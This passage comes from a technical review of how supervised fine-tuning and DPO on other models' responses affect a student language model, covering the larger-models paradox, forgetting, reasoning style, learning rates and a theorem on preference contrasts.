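Xu and colleagues call this the "Larger Models' Paradox" because a larger generator in the same family sometimes produced a worse student. For this student, the drops from Qwen 7B to 32B and from Llama 70B to 405B are both within the standard error of the difference between two scores, which is up to about 1.6 points with 805 questions in one benchmark and 500 in the other. But both drops recurred in four of the five smaller base models, so they are probably not just noise.

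The differences between families are more striking. Responses from the 2B Gemma model produced about as good a student as responses from the 70B and 405B Llama models. In another comparison, with different prompts and a 4B base model, GPT-4 was the worst of seven generators. The student trained on its responses scored 5.7, compared with 16.2 for the one trained on responses from Qwen 2.5 72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges marked the GPT-4 student down because GPT-4's responses are short.

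Their general explanation is compatibility: a good response is less useful if the student finds it too unfamiliar. They measure this by the student's average loss on a generator's responses before training, $L$, and combine it with the average score $r$ that a reward model gives those responses:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

CAR stands for compatibility-adjusted reward. A high loss lowers the reward, and $\beta$, set to 3 in the paper, controls how much. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.

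If compatibility matters, CAR should predict the ranking of generators better than the reward alone, but it barely does. The average rank correlation with the students' actual results was 0.87 for the reward alone and 0.89 for CAR, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment lowered the correlation very slightly, though both values round to 0.80. The best support for the idea comes from the training runs. The Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B base models both scored highest after SFT on responses from their own chat versions, ahead of every larger generator. This shows that the strongest generator isn't always the best one to imitate, though it has little practical use because anyone who has the chat version can simply use it.

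An LLM judge may reward style more than ability, so tests with correct answers matter here too. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 250,000 conversations from each of six generators and tested the results on nine benchmarks. No generator was best on all nine, and on three the best one had fewer than 10B parameters. The choice of generator affected chat scores much more than knowledge scores. AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0, with Qwen 2.5 72B far ahead. GPQA scores ranged only from 28 to 31, with a margin of error of 4 points. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranged from 29 to 33, and the highest came from training on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

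Feuer and Hegde also tested whether a student inherits its generator's particular strengths. They compared two generators, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, on six benchmarks. The generator that did better on a benchmark also produced the better student on three of the six, as expected by chance. But six benchmarks and one pair of generators are too few to settle the question.

These comparisons rank generators against each other, and none shows SFT making a student worse than it was before. For a base model, a poor generator may only mean a smaller gain. A student that is already well trained has less to gain, so a poor generator is more likely to lower its scores.

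### What the student has already learned

A base model has a lot to gain from SFT because it hasn't yet learned to answer questions in a chat, and almost any competent responses will teach it that. A tuned model can already do this, so further SFT has to improve the answers themselves, and copying a better model is an unreliable way to do that.

One reason is that a student can finish SFT far below its generator. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 12.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 100,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 24.9 when Geng and colleagues measured it. The student can't have been too small to copy the generator, because the two are the same size and share a base model. In the GSM8K example, the student finished 5.4 points below Llama 3.2 3B, and the Olmo student finished 18.7 points below Qwen3-32B.

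So the simple rule should compare a tuned student's current score with the score it would reach by imitation, which may be much lower than the generator's own score. The generator led the Olmo student by 12.9 points, but imitation left the student 18.7 points short of the generator, so the student's score fell. This arithmetic doesn't explain the shortfall or predict its size, but it shows how the same responses could help a base model and harm a tuned one.

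In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues saw large gains from SFT on thinking traces when they started from a less trained model. To choose their data mix, they fine-tuned an internal OLMo 2 checkpoint on 100,000 examples, and it averaged 39.2 on nine benchmarks. Adding up to 100,000 more from SYNTHETIC-2, a set of traces with verified answers, raised the average to 47.3 and the MATH score from 74.6 to 82.0. Some data still lowered the average, which fell to 34.5 when they replaced the code examples in the original mix with a different code dataset.

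Gains from a weaker generator can also stop sooner. Feuer and Hegde trained on 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 conversations from four sources. The student's average kept rising with three of them, but it soon levelled off with the original WildChat responses, which came mostly from GPT-3.5. The conjecture about Olmo 3 would predict this plateau for a student that has learned most of what a generator can teach it, but the Olmo student's scores fell rather than levelling off.

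Earlier training can also help later SFT. Ettinger and colleagues found that SFT for Olmo 3's Instruct version, which answers without a thinking trace, worked better when it started from the Think model that had already been through SFT. A development version averaged 47.8 with this starting point and 44.5 without it. The model apparently retained something useful from the thinking traces even though it no longer wrote them.

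However, the 7B Think model's AIME 2024 score fell from 69.6 after its own SFT stage to 6.7 after the further SFT that turned it into the Instruct model. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 67.8 to 20.0, while IFEval rose from 77.9 to 81.7. The developers accepted this because they wanted a model that answers quickly, and most of the loss presumably comes from dropping the thinking trace. A generator's strength also depends on whether it writes a thinking trace. Qwen3-32B scores about 80 on AIME 2024 with one and 27.9 without. A generator's benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to the value of its responses unless it was tested in the same mode that produced them.

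## Why does imitating another model lower scores the student already had?

SFT left the Olmo 3 student below its starting score, although its generator outscored it on every test. It also left the Tülu student worse at GSM8K than the 3B model it had copied. In 2026 a group of researchers tested four possible causes of such losses. The student may copy a weaker model's level of ability, fitting improbable text may damage it, training may act like random noise in its weights, or it may take up a style of reasoning that it isn't good at. The researchers favoured the last explanation, and most of the evidence fits it, though some of their tests are less decisive than they look.

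### Which scores fall

The researchers trained students on other models' responses to prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. The prompts were almost unrelated to the benchmarks, so the content of the training data couldn't easily explain a change in score. The students included Qwen3 models of 4B to 235B parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models that wrote the responses ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

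Most students kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, and on a set of olympiad problems. The size of the loss depended heavily on the pairing of student and generator, and within MATH-500 it was larger on harder problems. Removing the few simple sums in Alpaca made no difference.

The losses seem to grow with the amount of reasoning a student has to write, since an MMLU answer in these experiments was a single token, while an olympiad problem takes a long chain of reasoning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) saw a similar split in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use or bar-exam questions. Most of the loss was on tests where the model writes out its answer, such as code and mathematics, while scores on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable.

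IFEval doesn't fit this pattern as well. It was one of the written tests whose scores fell in Joshi and colleagues' runs, and Geng and colleagues' 8B student did much worse on both IFEval and MMLU after SFT on UltraFeedback-Weak. Part of the reason may be that the 2023 chatbots that generated UltraFeedback-Weak were probably worse at following detailed instructions than recent models. MMLU scores may also depend on whether the model has to reason in writing before it picks an option.

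The Alpaca experiments used only 200 problems per benchmark, which is enough to detect a large loss for a particular pair of models but not a loss of a point or two.

### Copying a weaker generator

Even chat responses carry some information about how capable their writer is, so a student that learns to write like a weaker model might also solve problems only as well as that model does.

To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line relating each student's drop in score to the difference in ability between student and generator. The line predicted a substantial drop even when the two were equally strong, and it reached zero only where the generator was about 13 points better. The fit depended mostly on the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and whose responses tended to do the most damage. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.39, so the difference in ability accounted for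 only about 15% of the variation in score drops.

Training on responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the Qwen students' scores, although both generators are stronger than the students. So a generator's weakness can't be the only cause. It may still contribute to the drop, since the stronger of Geng and colleagues' six Qwen generators produced better students.

### Fitting improbable text

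SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability. If the student gives a token probability $p$, the push on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so a token at 0.1 gets 90 times the push of a token at 0.99. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, and is the geometric mean of $1/p$ over the text's tokens. Text from another model usually has a higher perplexity for the student than the student's own text, and fitting it might change the weights in harmful ways.

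The best evidence for this cause comes from Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They trained chat models on the reference solutions to MATH or to MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and then tested them on other tasks. In a second run, they trained on the student's own responses, filtered for correctness. In a third, they used the reference solutions again but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 from the loss, which removed 20 to 24% of the tokens. The table gives the average change on tasks outside the training set, as a percentage of the starting score.

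| Student and training task | Reference solutions | Student's own responses | Reference solutions without improbable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 | −8.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 | −1.7 | −2.9 |

Dropping about a fifth of the tokens prevented nearly all of the decline in scores. Training on the reference solutions had also lowered scores on the task they were meant to teach. Llama 3 8B's MATH score fell 17.8% after training on MATH solutions, but rose 6.4% when Wu and colleagues masked the improbable tokens.

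The Alpaca experiments suggest otherwise, because the perplexity of a generator's responses was only weakly related to the drop in scores. The researchers also trained students to continue lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama 3.1 8B. The students found these lists more improbable than the chat responses, but training on them lowered scores much less.

The two sets of results are compatible. A perplexity above 2.5 means that the student gave the token a probability below 0.4. Many such tokens will be places where the writer took a step or used a notation that the student would not have chosen. Masking them leaves mostly text the student might have written anyway, so it also prevents the student from learning an unfamiliar way of working. Wu and colleagues' result would therefore follow from either explanation, but the number lists are hard to explain if improbability is the main cause.

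### Noise in the weights

The researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own responses and the generator's. A system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, labeled the student's own responses mode A and the generator's mode B. At test time the students lost ability in mode B and kept it in mode A. If SFT on another model's text simply scrambled the weights a little, the students should have become worse in both modes.

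This shows that the damage can depend on context, unlike damage from random noise. But the test is weaker than it appears, because the student spent half of the training practising its normal responses in mode A, which could have repaired some general damage in that mode. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the Qwen students still showed the split between modes, but Llama 3.3 70B got worse in both. The researchers suggest that it had trouble telling its own text from Llama 3.1 8B's.

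Other experiments count against the noise explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that large changes in the weights could leave old abilities intact while small ones sometimes destroyed them. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights moved in their own runs and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that lost a lot of ability and those that didn't.

### An unfamiliar reasoning style

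The researchers use "reasoning style" to mean the phrases and notation a model uses when it works through a problem, how it breaks the problem into steps, and when it checks a result. Qwen models, for instance, lay out their mathematics in LaTeX and Markdown, often even in ordinary chat. They stopped doing this after training on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely does it. Reinforcement learning had made the Qwen models good at solving problems in their own style, but it had not given them practice in Llama's.

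This would explain why a strong generator can lower the student's scores. The student picks up a style that works for the generator, but not the skill that goes with it. It would also explain how the Tülu student could score below the 3B model on GSM8K, though nobody has tested that case.

Several experiments support the idea:

- **Prefilled openings.** The researchers began a trained Qwen student's answer with text that the original Qwen had written, and let the student continue. Its scores rose much faster than those of Llama models given the same openings, so the benefit came from more than the useful working in the text.
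- **Number lists.** Continuing a list of numbers involves no written reasoning, so it should leave the student's style alone. As the style explanation predicts, it did little harm.
- **Answers without reasoning.** Two Qwen3 models can answer either with or without a thinking trace. The researchers trained them on the generator's responses with the trace switched off and tested them with it on. The students lost less, presumably because training had never touched the traces in which they did their reasoning.
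- **Samples in the prompt.** In some runs the training prompts included examples of the generator's answers, which gave the student a cue for writing that way. The researchers removed the examples at test time. This prevented much of the loss in Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B less. Prompts without real answers from the generator never helped.

Most of these results could be explained another way. Number lists look nothing like mathematics problems, so any damage might be limited to that kind of prompt. A thinking trace can also make up for a poor final answer. The results from prefilled openings are harder to explain in other ways because the openings changed only the text the student was continuing, not its weights.

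Style also has to mean more than tone of voice. The researchers had students write responses like a pirate, then trained the same students on those responses with the instruction removed. This changed how the students sounded but did little or no harm, except on IFEval, which penalises some of the resulting quirks. The vocabulary was a pirate's, but the reasoning steps were still the student's own. If the explanation is right, the harm comes from changing how the student breaks down and checks a problem. No experiment has yet changed those habits one at a time.

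### Lost ability and unused ability

A lower score can mean that the student has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but doesn't use it. The difference matters because an unused ability should be much easier to restore than a lost one.

In the most telling experiment, students damaged by training on Llama 3.1 8B's responses received a little more SFT, this time on chat responses they had written before the damage. Their mathematics scores usually recovered quickly. The chat responses were unrelated to the benchmarks and too few to teach olympiad mathematics, so the students must have kept most of their mathematical ability.

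The researchers call this their strongest evidence for the style explanation, but it fits equally well with the student having copied a weaker model's level of ability, because the student's own earlier responses would also cue its real level. The harm done by stronger generators distinguishes the two explanations.

Some models did not fully recover. Llama 3.3 70B stayed somewhat worse after full-weight training, even when it was trained on its own responses. The researchers let a damaged Qwen3 30B make up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. More attempts narrowed the gap between the damaged and original models but did not close it. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored some students' scores but not others'. Some of the ability may therefore be gone, or at least hard to reach.

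Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a similar recovery from a drop with a different cause. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which cut the model's IFEval score from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79%. The model trained on this mix then wrote new responses to general chat prompts, and its earlier version scored every token. Training on these scores brought IFEval back up to 83% and raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%.

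### How much is due to the learning rate?

A neural network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on specialised tasks cut general-ability scores by 33.2 points on average. One model improved its accuracy on mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0% but stopped following instructions about how to format its answers.

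In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RLVR on three new tasks. For SFT they used only correct responses, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tests, in points. A negative loss is an improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Student and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RLVR gain | RLVR loss elsewhere |
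|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In these results, SFT greatly lowered scores even when the responses were correct and came from a much larger model, but the size of the loss depended on the training settings. Joshi and colleagues repeated the worst case, Llama on MMLU, with other settings. One SFT run improved more on MMLU than their reproduction of Chen and colleagues' run, and it lost essentially nothing elsewhere. In another comparison, on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches made the score on the new task 1.0 point lower and scores on the old tasks 9.3 points higher.

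Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on the student's own responses, and found that it reduced both the damage and the gain. Batch size may explain some of the disagreement, because smaller batches give the student more training steps in each pass over the data.

Careful training settings don't always prevent SFT from lowering existing scores. On the bar exam, the best compromise Joshi and colleagues found gained 23.3 points but still lost 9.9 on old abilities. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that smaller learning rates greatly reduce the damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a counterexample. After one pass of SFT on reasoning data, the Qwen3-14B base model's IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3 at the higher learning rate and to 40.5 at a rate five times lower. The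 model trained at the lower rate had also learned less mathematics, so training may have stopped after it lost its old behavior but before it had fully learned the new behavior.

On UltraFeedback-Weak, Geng and colleagues tried learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and from $10^{-7}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO. Every SFT run therefore used a higher rate than every DPO run, and smaller updates may be one reason why DPO did no visible harm. They can't be the whole reason, because SFT also did worse than ORPO in Sun and colleagues' matched runs.

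SFT is always harmless at a low enough learning rate, since a rate of zero changes nothing, but such a rate is only worth using if the student still learns something useful. Joshi and colleagues' students did, because they had a new subject to learn. A tuned chat model has much less to gain from the responses of weaker chatbots.

### Distance from the starting model

Of the single quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence measures how much training has changed the model's responses.

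The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to say whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. This allowed many correct solutions, some much closer than others to what the network already did. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained 34 to 58%. When SFT used the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments.

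On this account, SFT does harm because it pulls the student towards the generator's distribution, however much the two differ. Reinforcement learning trains on the current student's own responses (on-policy data), so each update can only change how likely the student is to give responses it already produces. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also identifies on-policy data as the key to transferring gains from mathematics to other subjects, in both supervised and reward-based training.

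Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model on science questions with a version of SimPO, a preference-tuning method, using the SFT responses as the chosen ones and another model's wrong answers as the rejected ones. The model lost about as much of its earlier ability as it did under SFT, so contrasting two responses doesn't by itself protect old abilities. SimPO lacks DPO's reference model, which may have affected the result.

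### Why can a student's own responses still do harm?

SFT on the student's own responses should be safe if the lower scores come from imitating another model's style, but results are mixed. It did little or no harm in the Alpaca experiments. Geng and colleagues' student, however, lost 1.2 points after training on its own responses, and Thinking Machines found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own responses lowered its IFEval score at any practical learning rate.

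In theory, a model has nothing to learn from random samples of its own output. Averaged over everything it might write, the gradient of the SFT loss is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A real batch contains only a few samples, so its gradient isn't exactly zero and the model moves slightly. The remaining data then comes from a slightly different model than the one being trained. Thinking Machines suggests that these small errors build up. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that SFT on responses from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while generating fresh responses at the start of each pass largely prevented it.

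Geng and colleagues also used greedy decoding instead of random sampling, so the average gradient wasn't zero. Suppose the student gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6. Greedy responses contain that token every time, so SFT pushes its probability towards 1. The most likely token stays the same, so this can't fully explain a lower score, but it does move the student in a consistent direction.

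The two results may not conflict. On the three kinds of test they share, Geng and colleagues' student gained 0.4 points on MMLU and lost 0.8 on MATH and 1.9 on IFEval. With 200 problems per benchmark, the Alpaca experiments could easily have missed changes this small. They also had no coding test, and Geng and colleagues' student lost most on coding.

A student's own responses still seem safer than a stronger model's. When Thinking Machines added chat data to protect Qwen3-8B's chat abilities during training on company documents, responses from Qwen3-8B itself preserved those abilities better than responses from Qwen3-32B. The quality of the responses also matters. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to protect earlier skills by mixing the model's own responses to old prompts into later SFT. This worked with high-scoring responses, but low-scoring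 ones did worse than reusing the old training data. *Denser neq Better* reports that a model learning from its own current responses, with feedback from another copy of itself, can still forget earlier skills and sometimes collapses on unfamiliar tasks.

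## How can a contrast between two weak responses improve a stronger model?

SFT trains the student on everything in the response it copies, including habits that work for the generator but not for the student. DPO uses the same response, but each update also subtracts the effect of a second one, which leaves mostly the difference between the two. That difference can point towards better answers even when both responses are worse than the student's own.

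### The DPO gradient

The gradient of a loss shows how each weight affects it, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $m$ be the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out when we differentiate $m$ itself. Rafailov and colleagues obtain

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

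The bracket sets the direction of the update, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ sets its size. The weight is 0.5 before training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. DPO therefore makes its largest updates on pairs that the student still ranks incorrectly and smaller ones on pairs it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

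The gradient of the SFT loss on the chosen response is $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$. Apart from its scale, a DPO step is therefore an SFT step on the chosen response plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected one.

### What cancels and what remains

If both responses open with the same 20 tokens, those tokens add identical terms to the two log-probabilities, and the terms cancel in the subtraction. The length-normalised loss divides each log-probability by its response's length, so the terms don't fully cancel when the lengths differ. In the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs that worked best for Geng and colleagues, chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777. For a pair with those lengths, about 9% of the shared opening's contribution would remain.

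Once the responses diverge, the phrases they share cancel only approximately because they follow different text. One of these pairs answers a question about 30 cupcakes and a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, with three students absent. Both responses work out that 24 students are present. The 3B model then adds the two adults and correctly gets 4 cupcakes left over, while the 1.5B model leaves them out and gets 6. SFT on the correct response would also train the student on the 3B model's layout and phrasing. Under DPO, much of what the two responses share cancels, but the training signal for counting the adults remains.

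Most pairs are less alike than this. Geng and colleagues compared chosen and rejected responses using a text-embedding model and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.115, where 1 would mean the same direction. But even when individual pairs don't match, if a habit is equally common in the chosen and rejected responses, DPO makes it more likely about as often as it makes it less likely, so the effects roughly cancel over the whole dataset.

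*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simplified model of DPO, in which each response is a list of features and each pair moves the student along the difference between the two lists. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. If the rejected program returns the smallest number instead, the student learns to choose the maximum over the minimum. If the rejected program returns the largest number but never anything below zero, it already chooses the maximum, so the student learns only that the lower limit is wrong.

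If this account is right, a rejected response that has nothing in common with the chosen one should help little, because subtracting it removes nothing that matters. Cai and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 students with 7B to 72B parameters. They first trained the students with SFT on GPT-4o programs that passed their tests. They then used either more SFT on new GPT-4o programs or DPO with those new programs as the chosen responses, at the same learning rate and batch size.

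When the rejected responses were gibberish of matching length, DPO scored about the same as SFT for the 14B, 32B and 72B students, and somewhat better for the 7B one. When they were real but faulty programs from smaller models, DPO did better than with gibberish at all four sizes. DPO still gained up to 1.28 points over gibberish when Cai and colleagues attached the faulty programs to the wrong prompts, and up to 0.73 points when they shuffled the tokens inside those programs.

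These differences are small for a test of 5,000 problems, though they went in the same direction for every student. They also complicate the quality-gap explanation. A shuffled program attached to the wrong prompt contains no particular mistake about that prompt, so part of what the students learned from DPO must have been more general than "this answer is better than that one".

Cancellation can also fail during training. *InfoPO* (2025) points out that the rejected response's gradient grows as that response becomes less likely, while the chosen response's gradient shrinks. The push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so a rejected token with probability 0.1 is pushed down nine times as hard as a chosen token with probability 0.9 is pushed up. When the two responses share tokens, the stronger push can lower the probability of the chosen response too. In a toy example in *Rethinking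 DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and adding an SFT term to the loss prevented this.

### Teaching a model to write more headings

Response quality is hard to control precisely, so Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a "better" response was one with more bold headings. They added a request for bolded sections to prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then wrote responses with an exact number of headings, and a program checked the count. The student was the same model, which normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. Each run used 16,384 examples.

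| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the student's heading count towards three. DPO on the same kind of response, preferred over one with two headings, raised the count to 81.1. No response in the training data had more than three headings, so the student can't have copied that number. It learned that more headings were better. With the labels reversed, so that the response with two headings was preferred, the student used fewer than two.

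The equal pairs were a control, with the same number of headings in both responses. Training on them used the same loss and the same kind of text, but the student's heading count hardly changed. The increase to 81.1 therefore came from the one-heading difference in the other pairs.

SFT wasn't pure imitation either, since training on responses with nine headings produced responses that averaged 24.6. A few responses with very many headings could have raised the average that much, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

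The 81.1 result also shows a risk of this training. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the trained model put nearly every word in bold, which made the answer almost unreadable. The model improved on the feature that the pairs contrasted, but it became worse at answering the question. The DPO loss doesn't set three headings as a target. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows, but here it didn't shrink soon enough to prevent the overuse of bold.

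This experiment makes overshooting especially likely because every pair differs in the same way, so all the updates push in one direction. Ordinary preference data is more varied. Geng and colleagues read through their Qwen pairs and found no single way in which the 3B responses were always better. Some were correct where the 1.5B response was wrong, some had more detail, and some explained an answer that the 1.5B response only stated. A student trained on such pairs is less likely to take any one habit to an extreme.

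### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues proved a theorem about logistic regression to explain why the direction of a contrast can be right when both responses are poor. Each model is a list of $d$ weights, which we can picture as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. The inputs are random points in that space, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The model answers yes to inputs on one side of a plane perpendicular to its arrow and no to those on the other side. An ideal arrow $\theta^*$ gives the true answers.

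A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one. The accuracy is $1 - \text{angle}/180°$, so a model whose arrow is at right angles to the ideal does no better than guessing. Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student that learns from two weaker generators.

| Model | Accuracy | Angle from the ideal | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
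| Student | 80% | 36° | 0.809 |
| Generator of chosen answers | 70% | 54° | 0.588 |
| Generator of rejected answers | 60% | 72° | 0.309 |

Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. This is the DPO gradient without the weight $\sigma(-m)$. When the two generators give the same answer, the two terms cancel exactly and the student learns nothing. Only disagreements count, and averaged over all inputs they move the student's arrow in the direction

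$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the generators' arrows, scaled to length 1. Each arrow has a part that points along the ideal and a part at right angles to it, which represents the model's errors. The chosen generator has more of the useful part, so subtracting the rejected generator leaves some of it over. This holds however inaccurate the two generators are, as long as the chosen one is better.

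The subtraction also leaves the generators' errors, which might make the student worse. The theorem says that training can improve the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the three cosines from the table, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the error parts of the three arrows. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the generators and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In the example it is $(0.588-0.309)(1-0.809^2)$, or about 0.096. The second term is the noise, which is harmful when the chosen generator's errors resemble the student's more than the rejected generator's do.

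Geng and colleagues argue that the noise is usually small because two random arrows in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.02. The generators' errors therefore hardly overlap with the student's, and the useful signal outweighs the noise. For this example, they show that at least 90% of such generator pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions, far fewer than the billions of weights in a language model.

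The labels can be quite unreliable. If the two generators' errors are perpendicular, the generators disagree on 44% of inputs, and the chosen answer is correct in only 61% of those cases. Real preference data can be about as noisy. Sun and colleagues checked the size rule on their mathematics pairs. When exactly one response was correct, it came from the larger model about two thirds of the time.

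### How much can the simple student gain?

A positive $\kappa$ guarantees only that the first steps help. The student moves in a straight line, and if it goes too far, the generators' errors build up until they outweigh the benefit. Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in training length. Cai and colleagues' model of DPO has a similar limit, because the advantage of a good source of rejected responses grows in proportion to the total step size, while the possible error grows with its square.

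Geng and colleagues don't report how large the sweet spot's gain is for the 80% student, so the figures below are a separate calculation from their formulas. The calculation uses arrows of length 1. In the first two rows, all three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, as random errors nearly would be.

| Case | Training | Best accuracy along the way | Accuracy if training never stops |
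|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | Prefer the 70% generator over the 60% one | 80.2% | 57.0% |
| Unrelated errors | Imitate the 70% generator | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Partly shared errors | Prefer the 70% generator over the 60% one | 80.6% | 58.6% |
| Partly shared errors | Imitate the 70% generator | 80.0% (no gain) | 70.0% |

With unrelated errors, preference tuning adds at best 0.2 points. The student loses the whole gain once it has moved about twice as far as the best point, and it eventually falls below both generators. The 0.2-point gain is much smaller than the 6.2 points that Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained from Qwen pairs, so the theorem shows that such a gain is possible in principle but does not explain its size.

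The second row shows a bigger problem, which is that the theorem explains how preference tuning can raise a student's score but not why SFT lowers it. Imitating the 70% generator also helps at first, and by much more. The generator is less accurate than the student but makes different errors, so moving slightly towards it can correct some of the student's mistakes. The student falls to 70% only when it imitates the generator fully.

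Shared errors could account for both effects. In the last two rows, each generator's errors have a cosine of 0.6 with the student's, and the remaining components of the two generators' errors are perpendicular to each other. The 70% generator now repeats many of the student's mistakes, so imitating it hurts from the first step. Preference tuning still helps because the rejected generator makes those mistakes too, and subtracting that generator's errors cancels them. Language models tend to get the same questions wrong, so this case is more realistic than the first, but 0.6 is only an illustrative value.

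Shared errors also matter when the student writes the chosen responses itself, as in one of Geng and colleagues' experiments. The chosen responses then contain the student's own errors, so the argument about random arrows no longer applies. By the same formulas, training the student to prefer its own answers over those of a 70% generator with unrelated errors would make it worse, because it would move away from useful information in the other model's answers. The student would improve only if the cosine between the two models' errors were above about 0.53. Both models in that experiment were Llamas, and the errors of models from one family may well overlap that much.

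The assumption of random errors can fail in another way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider habits that have nothing to do with quality, such as using bullet points. Suppose that one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, and that they have the habit in fractions $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses. Someone who looked only for that habit could then guess which response was chosen with accuracy

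$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

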